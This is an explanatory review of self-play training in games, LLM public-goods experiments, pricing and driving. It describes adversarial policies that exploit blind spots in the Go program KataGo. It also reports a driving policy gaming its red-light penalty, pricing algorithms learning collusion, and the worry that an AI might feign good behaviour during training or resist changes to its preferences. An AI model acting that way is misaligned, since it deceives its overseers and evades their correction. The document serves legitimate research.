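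The table gives the average change in a model's contribution, in points per round, when it believed it was playing itself. Both players had the same instructions in these games.

| Model | Common good, first study | Rules only, first study | Own payoff, first study | Common good, second study | Rules only, second study | Own payoff, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
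| Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

The first study's results only partly fit the twin argument. Models trying to maximise their own payoff gave more when they believed they were playing themselves, as they should if the argument is right. But models given cooperative instructions gave less, and models given only the rules gave about the same amount. In the second study, most of the differences were small, and the increase among self-interested models mostly disappeared.

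The constant reminders may have caused some of the original effect. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained that it was reading its seventh reminder about the rules and its opponent, and it took the repetition as a sign that it was supposed to compete.

In a third study, the models actually played copies of themselves. Four instances of one model, all with the same instructions, played 50 games in each condition. When told it was playing copies, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round with cooperative instructions, but showed no significant change with self-interested ones. With self-interested instructions, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change with any instructions. Since the players were copies in both conditions, these differences came from what the researchers told them. The models rarely mentioned playing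 themselves in the first study and gave no reasons in the other two, so it is unclear whether any of them used the twin argument.

### Copies in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the twin argument gives copies no reason to cooperate. A rock-paper-scissors player that is certain its twin will make the same move expects a draw whatever it chooses. In chess, two copies could agree to draw every game, but they would average zero, just as they do when they play to win. Together they can't do better than this, whether they reason evidentially or causally.

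The copies would gain from a truce only if the rewards depended on more than who won. For example, if every move reduced both players' rewards slightly, both would do better with a quick draw than a long one. But the rewards would then no longer add up to zero, and the game would be mixed-motive.

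## Does training against a copy instil a skill, or a wish to see the other lose?

A chess player who wants to win chooses the same moves as one who wants the opponent to lose, so we can't tell from a record of victories which preference self-play has produced, or whether it has produced any. Researchers have found plenty of skill in AlphaZero's network and in what simulated wrestlers learn to do. They weren't trying to measure preferences, but a few of their results bear on the question.

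### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game in training, so its network might have represented chess in a way no human player would recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked this with probes. A probe is a very simple model that tries to predict a fact about a position, such as whether the player to move is in check, from the activity inside the network. It calculates

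g(z) = w · z + b

where z is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for the position. The researchers fit w and b and leave the network's own weights alone. If the probe does well on new positions, and much better than a probe given only the raw board, the network has done some of the work of extracting that fact.

The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and probed for concepts that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate a position, along with 116 concepts of their own. They could at least partly recover many of these concepts. For many, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly.

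One of these concepts was whether the opponent could checkmate on the next move. In an earlier version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) conclude that the network takes account of the opponent's possible moves as well as its own. Any good chess player has to do this, whatever they feel about the opponent.

A probe finds only a correlation, so it can detect information that the network never uses. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, addressed part of this problem in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Besides using probes, they built positions that AlphaZero could win only by using a particular pattern. One pattern is the bridge, two pieces that a player can join in two ways, so the opponent can't block both. By the end of training, AlphaZero could use every such pattern to win.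 The researchers did not alter the network's internal representations to see whether its moves would change.

AlphaZero also seems to have learned ideas that people had not. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns of network activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, together solved 13 of 52 puzzles based on these concepts, then 24 of 51 new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions to the first set. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since there were only four players and some of the improvement may have come from learning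 to expect strange moves.

One of AlphaZero's concepts combined improving its own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, it moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, which allows a queen sacrifice a few moves later. Making the opponent's position worse is a large part of chess skill, so a program can be good at it without wanting anything beyond the win.

AlphaZero also does less than people do to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In a preprint of the same study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) note that a human player in a drawn position may complicate the game in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so it looks for the best move against an equally strong opponent.

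### Winning by half a point

In May 2017 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the world's top Go player, Ke Jie, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explained that "AlphaGo always tries to maximize its probability of winning", not the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that other Go programs trained this way also choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin. AlphaZero doesn't favour quicker wins either, which Schut and colleagues attribute to its loss function having no term for winning quickly. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out that a program that plays slack moves in a winning position occasionally loses its advantage.

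Rewarding the margin instead would change how a program plays. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while another wins by 40 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The average margin is 0.4 points for the first move and 5 for the second, so a program trained on the margin would choose the second and usually lose. Some designers use the score anyway. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a program trained on a small board using the score alone, and notes that KataGo, a strong Go program, combines the chance of winning with a function of the score.

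These programs pass up extra points when the win is safe, even if they could take them without risk. If self-play had given them a general taste for crushing opponents, they should have taken the points. This is only modest evidence against spite, because the programs had no information about the score difference and so could hardly have developed a taste for it. The result is also compatible with a preference for the other side's defeat, since a loss by half a point is still a loss.

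### Wrestling and hide-and-seek

The simulated sumo wrestlers that Bansal and colleagues trained look more aggressive than a chess program. They earned 1,000 points for knocking the opponent down or pushing it out of the ring and lost 1,000 when the opponent did the same to them. Humanoid wrestlers learned a stable fighting stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to wait at the edge of the ring and step aside.

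None of these tactics had its own reward. Early in training, the wrestlers also earned points for staying upright near the centre of the ring, but the researchers gradually reduced these points to zero. Wrestlers that kept earning them throughout training learned only to stand up and move to the centre. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a short account of the same work, attributes the tactics to simple goals combined with competitive pressure.

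Hide-and-seek produced longer chains of tactics. In a 2020 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, one team scored by staying out of sight and the other by finding it. The hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them.

In both experiments, the agents became good at thwarting each other, which was the only way to earn the reward. Neither experiment gave them a chance to sacrifice some of their own reward to hurt an opponent, or to leave an opponent alone without losing any.

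### Why winning doesn't reveal the preference

The difficulty is a matter of simple algebra. Let s be a player's own score and o the other player's. A self-regarding player wants to raise s, a rivalrous player wants to raise its lead, s − o, and a purely spiteful player wants to lower o, which is the same as raising −o. In a zero-sum game o = −s, so

- s = s
- s − o = 2s
- −o = s

The three quantities differ only by a positive constant factor, so the three players rank all outcomes and gambles in the same order. They therefore can't be distinguished by how they play zero-sum games, even against thousands of different opponents.

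Some kinder players behave the same way. Suppose a player maximises s + wo, where s is its own score, o is the other player's score, and w is the weight it gives to o. In a zero-sum game this equals (1 − w)s, so the player will try to win as long as w is less than 1. A player with w = 0.5, who values the other's points half as much as its own, would still play chess to win. Only a player who weighs both scores equally would be indifferent to the result.

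The sumo game does separate the three preferences, because a draw penalised both wrestlers as much as a loss. A self-regarding wrestler would gain nothing by turning a loss into a draw, because it loses 1,000 points either way. A rivalrous wrestler would fight for the draw, because it would end level with its opponent instead of 2,000 points behind. A purely spiteful wrestler would be as satisfied with a draw as with a win, because the opponent loses 1,000 points in both. The wrestlers learned to win, which counts against pure spite but fits the other two preferences. Their behaviour once they could no longer win might have helped distinguish those two, although a wrestler that held on for a draw could just be repeating habits it had learned for winning.

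### A choice that separates them

A cleaner test would let a player choose how many points it and another player receive. Suppose option A gives each player 5 points, option B gives the chooser 4 and the other player 1, and option C gives the chooser 1 and the other player 0.

| Preference | Quantity to maximise | A (5, 5) | B (4, 1) | C (1, 0) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regarding | s | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
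| Rivalrous | s − o | 0 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Spiteful | −o | −5 | −1 | 0 | C |
| Prosocial | s + o | 10 | 5 | 1 | A |

A purely spiteful player gives up four points to leave the other with nothing. Self-regarding and prosocial players both choose A, so distinguishing them requires a second choice, for example between D, which gives the chooser 5 and the other 1, and E, which gives each player 4. A self-regarding player takes D, and a player who maximises the total takes E.

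These choices would miss weak preferences. A player chooses A over B whenever w is above −1/4, so one that is only slightly rivalrous still takes A. It chooses E over D only if w is above 1/3, so one that is only slightly generous still takes D. A more sensitive test would offer a choice between 5 points each and 5 for the chooser with none for the other. The chooser gets 5 points either way, so even a slight preference about the other player's score should affect the choice. A self-regarding player has no reason to prefer either option, so the test would need many repetitions with varied order and wording.

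The test's setup can also affect the choice. If the other player could respond later, a player that cared only about itself might choose A to encourage cooperation, or B to weaken a competitor. If the player thought the higher score would win a prize, B would make sense even if it had no interest in the other player. And if the policy kept learning during the test, its later choices would partly reflect the test's rewards, so the researchers would have to freeze its weights.

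This test can't be run on AlphaZero, which accepts only board positions and produces only moves, but it can be run on a language model because the options can be described in a sentence.

### How training might favour spite

The main argument that competitive training could produce spite comes from Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023). They define a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This definition is broader than the pure spite in the table, because it includes vengefulness and hostility to a particular group. It would also cover a rivalrous agent that valued the other's loss for its own sake.

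They worry about spite because it makes conflict more attractive. If a fight would destroy resources on both sides, a spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as partial compensation for its own, so it is less willing to settle. They also expect an advanced system to protect its preferences from change, which would make spite harder to remove later than an ordinary bad habit.

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways in which training could select for spite:

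- *As a commitment.* An agent that truly wants to punish others will do so even when punishing no longer pays. If others know this, they may give in to its demands, so the agent does better than one whose threats are bluffs.
- *As a direct proxy for reward.* If harming others reliably raises an agent's reward, training may produce an agent that values the harm itself.
- *By imitation.* A system that learns from people who retaliate when it does them no good may learn to want retaliation.
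- *Through other failures of generalisation.* A preference that was useful or harmless in training may become spiteful in new situations.

The second possibility, a wish to see the other lose, applies most directly to zero-sum self-play, where lowering the opponent's score always raises one's own. It also applies to any procedure that selects agents by relative performance, even if the game is not zero-sum. Suppose three agents score 10, 11 and 7, and the procedure keeps only the top scorer. If the first agent can lower the second's score by 3 by giving up 1 point of its own, the scores become 9, 8 and 7, and the first agent is kept. If the procedure instead rewarded each agent's own score, the attack would only lower the first agent's reward by a point.

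The commitment mechanism fits naive self-play less well. A threat helps a player only if it changes what the other player does. Naive self-play holds the copy fixed when it calculates an update, so the update doesn't reward a player for teaching its copy to back down in later games. A threat could still help within a single game if the copy detected signs of it and responded.

Training can also leave a harsh tendency in place without testing it. Macé and colleagues give the example of grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. If two players both use it, neither defects, so the punishment never happens and training has no chance to soften it. Both players seem cooperative until they meet one that defects by mistake.

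### Proposed changes to training

If these mechanisms are real, developers could weaken them with fairly little effort. Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents on their own scores instead of their rank, adding some reward for benefiting others, and searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour so that training can penalise it. They would also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities, except where a safety method depends on competition, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

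They would also remove games that resemble Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The more likely one driver is to keep going, the less the other gains by doing so, so a reputation for not minding a crash is valuable. For systems that learn from people, they suggest filtering spiteful examples out of the data and instructing the people who provide demonstrations.

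Macé and colleagues are not confident that any of this would work. Spite is hard to tell apart from justified punishment, and an agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit. Developers also won't adopt changes that make their systems much less capable. Making a well-intentioned system less spiteful might backfire if its rivals noticed and offered it worse deals. The researchers expect this effect to be small, because rivals often won't know what the system prefers.

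Macé and colleagues' largest doubt is whether developers can shape the goals of a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong. If early motives influence later ones, the changes help only if developers can predict which motives training will produce and how those motives will combine into a final goal. If early motives make little difference, the changes help only if the system adopts the goal that the reward suggests, rather than pursuing another goal and behaving well just to get through training. The researchers say they would give up this work if research showed that such predictions were impossible.

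### Contests that reward rank

Contests meant to encourage cooperation can also create a reason for spite when they reward relative performance. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses tournaments in which people submit strategies for games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy plays every other, and the organisers reward those with the highest total scores.

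Suppose players can occasionally take 100 points from an opponent without being detected, and without gaining or losing any themselves. Someone paid in proportion to points has no reason to do it. Someone paid by rank does, because the opponent may fall below them in the table, and they would even give up a few points to do it. With only two entrants, the contest for first place is zero-sum whatever the underlying game. In the earlier choice between A, B and C, both B and C would win such a contest, while A would only tie.

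The incentive is weaker in a large tournament, where a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. Oesterheld also guesses that it mattered little in past prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because the game gives players few ways to hurt an opponent without hurting themselves much. More complex games may give them many such ways.

His solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. Lowering an opponent's score then can't improve a strategy's rank. However, each strategy meets about half as many opponents, so the results are less reliable. The incentive to lower opponents' scores would return if outsiders combined the two tables and gave the prestige to the overall winner.

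A designer of self-play training can't use this solution in chess, because the rules make one side's gain the other's loss. The solution could work in a mixed-motive game, where the competition comes only from how the designer selects policies.

### Reasons to doubt that self-play produces spite

AlphaZero may have nobody to be spiteful towards. Its input describes the pieces on the board, recent positions and details such as castling rights, but not the opponent's identity or goals. The network does represent the opponent's threats, but it needs this information to choose its own moves, and its estimate of the opponent's prospects is its estimate of its own with the sign reversed. Macé and colleagues make the related point that, in evolutionary models, selection doesn't favour preferences about others if individuals can't observe each other's preferences.

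This objection is strong for board-game programs and fairly strong for the wrestlers, which saw their opponent's body but not its reward. It is much weaker for general-purpose models. A language model is trained on text about people's hopes, humiliations and defeats before it plays its first game, so it already has a concept of someone else losing, and training could attach a value to that concept.

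Another possibility is that training produces a rule that applies only to the game, and no wider preference. Training rewards moves regardless of the reason for them, so a policy that follows "in chess, play towards checkmate" earns as much reward as one that follows "make the other player lose".

A model that trains on hundreds of different games is a harder case, because one general rule may be easier to learn than hundreds of separate ones. That rule could be "leave the other player worse off", but it could equally be "find out how this game is scored and do that", which is about as simple and also works in cooperative tasks. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that a simple wish to punish might be easier to learn than a calculation of when punishment helps, so simplicity doesn't show which rule the model would learn.

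The most practical objection is that spite lowers a policy's own score once training includes games in which both players can gain. A policy loses one point each time it chooses B instead of A, and four each time it chooses C, so training on its own score will push it towards A. This applies to general-purpose models as much as to small ones, and perhaps more, since much of their training involves no opponent.

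Adding mixed-motive games to training on chess discourages spite only if those games include choices where harming the other player lowers a player's own score, and only if the reward counts that score and not the player's rank. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition. Defecting raises a player's own score, increases its lead and lowers the other's score, whatever the other player does. Self-regarding, rivalrous and spiteful players therefore all defect, and training gives them no reason to change. Even with suitable games, a model that can tell them apart from chess might learn to set its rivalry aside in those games and keep it for chess.

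## Does what is learned against copies work with other opponents and partners?

A policy trained by self-play has only played with copies of itself, so its training results are weak evidence of how well it will play with others. In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem implies that a policy at equilibrium would at least break even against every opponent. There is no such guarantee when players have to work together, and a policy can be excellent with its copies but nearly useless with anyone else.

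### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

KataGo learned Go by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and with enough search it is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. AlphaZero's search uses one network for both players, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo on any position, but they didn't need its weights.

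The adversary began with random weights and would have lost nearly every game to the finished KataGo, so it first played an early version from KataGo's training. It moved to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, the adversary was ahead when the game ended. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

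They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. The trick worked against the unpatched program too:

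| Simulations KataGo ran per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo takes over an hour per move to run 10 million simulations on a good home computer, but it is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the adversary's 97.3% win rate at 4,096 simulations earns it 0.946 points per game. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

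The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human professionals, but even amateurs beat the adversary. In the simplified version of Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top theory, a player this weak should have had no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues note that their result goes against the expectation that such cycles fade as skill increases.

Other networks have this weakness too. Without further training, the second adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to exploit the weakness by studying game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

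### Attempts to repair KataGo

Self-play corrects a mistake only if the opposing copy exploits it. If both copies evaluate a ring of stones as safe, neither tries to capture it, and training rarely produces a game that exposes the error. More search helps only partly, because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Tesauro had worried about a similar problem in games without dice.

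KataGo's developer responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023 the adversary could win none of 50 games against a new network that ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 simulations per move.

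Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later networks that had received more than twice as much of this extra training. One new adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move. It used a new trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which a rule against repeating positions stops KataGo from recapturing. Another adversary used the earlier ring attack and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations per move.

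The researchers also trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest adversary, then the adversary trained until it could win again. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 simulations, though only 4% when it used 4,096. The adversary from the last round had used more computing power than the new one and still won 42% at 65,536 simulations. The repeated training made KataGo harder to beat, but no adversary needed as much computing power as KataGo.

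Tseng and colleagues' third defence was to replace the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board and might therefore have trouble with a large ring of stones. They trained a program that used a vision transformer instead, and estimated that it played at the level of the top human players. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games.

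After ruling out convolution, they consider self-play itself a likely cause, because playing a single opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning may discourage exploration. They reached this explanation by elimination. A direct test would require training a Go program of similar strength in a league or with PSRO, then attacking it. They recommend such methods, but say a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness either. The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for today's KataGo.

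### Why copies settle on arbitrary conventions

An opponent has to find a mistake to exploit it, but two partners can fail even when neither makes a mistake, if each has learned a sensible way of playing that depends on the other playing the same way.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating. If they pull the same one, both receive its value; otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

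Suppose a policy pulls lever i with probability p(i) and the lever is worth v(i). When the policy is paired with a copy, pulling that lever earns v(i) × p(i) on average. If the random starting weights make lever 4 slightly more likely than the others, lever 4 also earns slightly more, so training makes it more likely still. The copies end up pulling lever 4 every time and score 1, the maximum. Another training run might settle on lever 7 and also score 1. But a policy from the first run scores 0 when paired with one from the second. If each run settles on one of the nine levers at random, two policies from different runs match only one time in nine, so their average score is about 0.11.

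The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, so two strangers who both noticed this would score 0.9 by choosing it. But self-play gives a policy no incentive to choose it, because two copies score higher by agreeing on any other lever.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes the training objective so that the policy can't rely on arbitrary labels. If J(π₁, π₂) is the average score of two partners, ordinary self-play looks for the policy π with the highest J(π, π). Other-Play instead maximises

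J(π, φ(π)), averaged over random φ

where φ relabels the partner's game in a way that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Here it shuffles the nine equal levers. A policy that always pulls lever 4 now has a partner who pulls any of the nine, so it scores 0.11. The shuffle doesn't affect the tenth lever, which still scores 0.9, and training picks that one. The designer has to know in advance which labels are interchangeable, which is easy for levers or suits of cards and much harder for most real tasks.

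The cooperative card game Hanabi is a more demanding test. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and players use a limited number of hints about colour and number to help each other play cards in order. The maximum score is 25. Copies can give the hints private meanings, such as "a hint about red means play your newest card". Another training run might use blue for the same purpose, because the colours are interchangeable. Misunderstood hints can lose the game, since three wrongly played cards end it with no points.

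Hu and colleagues trained several policies with each method, changing only the random seed, and then paired policies from different runs. These are the approximate scores:

| Training method | With a copy | With a policy from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24 | 2.5 |
| Self-play, also predicting its own cards | 24 | 18 |
| Other-Play | 24 | 15 |
| Other-Play, also predicting its own cards | 24 | 22 |

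Scores with copies are the same in all four rows, so a designer who looked only at those scores would miss the difference. Training a policy to predict its own cards as an extra task helped about as much as Other-Play, perhaps because it steers the policy towards hints that describe the cards literally. In a preliminary test, Other-Play policies also scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-play policies.

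Micah Carroll and colleagues had found a similar problem with human partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn the same points for every soup they serve. Policies trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Policies trained alongside a model of human play did better with people.

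Carroll and colleagues explain that this is less of a problem in zero-sum games, because a policy that expects a perfect opponent can only do better than it expected against a weaker one. In a cooperative game, a policy that expects a perfect partner may do worse than it expected, for example by waiting at the counter for an onion that its partner never brings.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

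In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over Europe and submit their orders simultaneously. An army can seldom advance without support from another army, which may belong to another player. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues described DORA, a program they trained without human games on the version that has no negotiation. DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, it learned a strategy incompatible with those of programs that had started from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the full game has several equilibria, and that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman play with others.

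The minimax guarantee applies to the two-player variant because whatever one player fails to win, the other gets. A policy from any equilibrium secures the value of the game, even if the opponent learned a different equilibrium, but this guarantee no longer holds when a third player is added.

In a zero-sum game with three players, an equilibrium strategy learned against copies can still lose when the other players change. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cal each secretly name one of the other two. If two players name each other, they gain 1 point each and the third loses 2. If no two players name each other, nobody scores. Ann and Bob naming each other is an equilibrium, whatever Cal does, because no one can do better by switching alone. Bob and Cal naming each other is also an equilibrium. If Ann has learned to name Bob in games with copies that always pair up that way, she earns 1 point per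 round with them. If she then plays the same strategy with a Bob and a Cal who have learned to name each other, she loses 2 points per round.

Naming Cal instead wouldn't help Ann. The other two can always pair up, so no strategy guarantees her more than −2. A policy for seven-player Diplomacy is in a similar position, because the six other players may support or attack it according to habits it didn't encounter in training.

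Later researchers made more progress by adding human games. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), earlier work on Diplomacy showed that agents coordinate better with people if training penalises them for straying too far from human play.

### Pricing algorithms and new rivals

The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied learned to keep prices high and to punish rivals for cutting them. This too is a convention that depends on the rival responding as expected. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) points out that firms train their algorithms in one environment and use them in another, so an algorithm may face a rival it did not train with. In the paper's tests against such rivals, the high prices disappeared, and further learning did not bring them back. The paper attributes this to overfitting,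 meaning that the algorithms had learned to collude with one particular rival.

The collusion was more robust when the algorithms had less information. Algorithms that could respond only to their own last price, and not to their competitors', had to learn simpler patterns, and in some of the simulated markets these patterns also worked with new rivals. The paper therefore advises regulators to watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) manually overrode some of the prices set by trained algorithms and found the algorithms "easy to fool", which would make them risky for a firm to use unsupervised.

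Real markets are harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that in the German petrol study, margins in places with two competing stations rose by 28% once both had adopted pricing software, while prices at local monopolies did not change. This is hard to reconcile with the simulations unless the stations' software learned from the competitor while in use. According to the same article, the size of the threat in other markets is still disputed.

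### Learning to drive among copies

The best evidence that a policy trained only with copies of itself can cope with unfamiliar agents comes from driving, where drivers compete for space on the road but all want to avoid a crash.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which up to 150 road users share a map. One network with six million weights controlled every road user, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and each acted to maximise its own reward. The network trained without any human driving data, covering 1.6 billion km (about 9,500 years of driving) in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

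The simulator rewarded road users for reaching their goals and keeping to their lanes, and penalised them for crashing, running red lights or accelerating too hard. It randomised the weight of each reward and penalty for each road user, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. For each road user, the policy received that user's weights as an input but not those of anyone else. It could not rely on an approaching car to stop, even though the same network was driving that car. It had to judge other road users by their behaviour, as did the learners that Weis and colleagues trained.

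Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three driving benchmarks. It had not been trained on any of them, yet it beat the best specialised system on each. On Waymax, which recreates situations recorded on American roads, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed the collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided five of them. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, none of which they blamed on the policy.

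Simple rules, rather than people or copies of the policy, controlled the other vehicles in these benchmarks. In Waymax, those vehicles followed paths that human drivers had taken, while a program adjusted their speed. The most impressive figure, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a test in which the policy controlled every vehicle and all of them were set to put safety first.

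### Later driving experiments

Several groups have since built on Gigaflow, with mixed results. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their transformer policy scored 29, 17 and 23 out of 100 on three sets of routes in CARLA, another driving benchmark, where Gigaflow scored 93, 99 and 92. A second policy with a different network design scored 30, 27 and 18.

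Most of this gap has little to do with driving among strangers. The transformer policy took wrong turns on unfamiliar maps, and it sometimes avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. It hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it got stuck when it tried to overtake and met an oncoming car. Both cars would brake in time, and then neither would move. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

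The researchers tested the same policy with copies of itself in 63 junction scenes, in which a car on a main road and one on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no crashes, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although the side road had the stop line. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had evidently found some other way to decide who went first, and a human driver who expected the main road to have priority would not know it.

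Cornelisse and colleagues measured the effect of such habits by testing one policy alongside different drivers. Its reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. In one test, copies of the policy drove all the other vehicles. In another, the other vehicles replayed the recorded movements of real drivers.

They then tried adding a little human data. First they trained a second network, τ, to imitate human drivers, and froze it. During self-play they added a penalty to the policy's loss,

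λ × Σ τ(a) log[τ(a)/π(a)], summed over the possible actions a

where τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the imitator and the policy give to an action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the imitator would brake 90% of the time and drive on 10% of the time. For a policy that brakes half the time, the sum is about 0.37. For one that brakes only 10% of the time, it is about 1.76. Training thus pushes hardest where the policy rarely does what people usually do.

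| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions it caused among recorded drivers | Left the road among recorded drivers | Trips completed safely among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With half an hour of human driving data, the policy caused two-thirds fewer collisions. But it also left the road more often, so the share of trips it completed safely hardly changed. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the policy, so the test doesn't show how it and human drivers would have adjusted to each other.

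*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which only maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and uses a large model of human driving to guide self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from images, and reports that what they learn carries over to real-world images after some adaptation. Sisask and colleagues still consider their own policies' collision rates too high for real roads.

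### Telling miscoordination from conflict

When two cars brake and then sit facing each other, their habits may clash, or each may be refusing to reverse so that the other has to. To tell which, a researcher can vary whether the cars share a convention and whether each receives its own score or their joint score.

| Partners' conventions | Scoring | Result if the problem is miscoordination | Result if the problem is conflict |
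|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Separate | Bad | Bad |
| Shared | Separate | Good | Bad |
| Different | Joint | Bad | Good |

If the cars pass each other smoothly once they share a convention, the problem was miscoordination, whereas it is conflict if one car correctly predicts what the other will do and still takes the road from it. Many real failures will involve both, and then each change should help a little.

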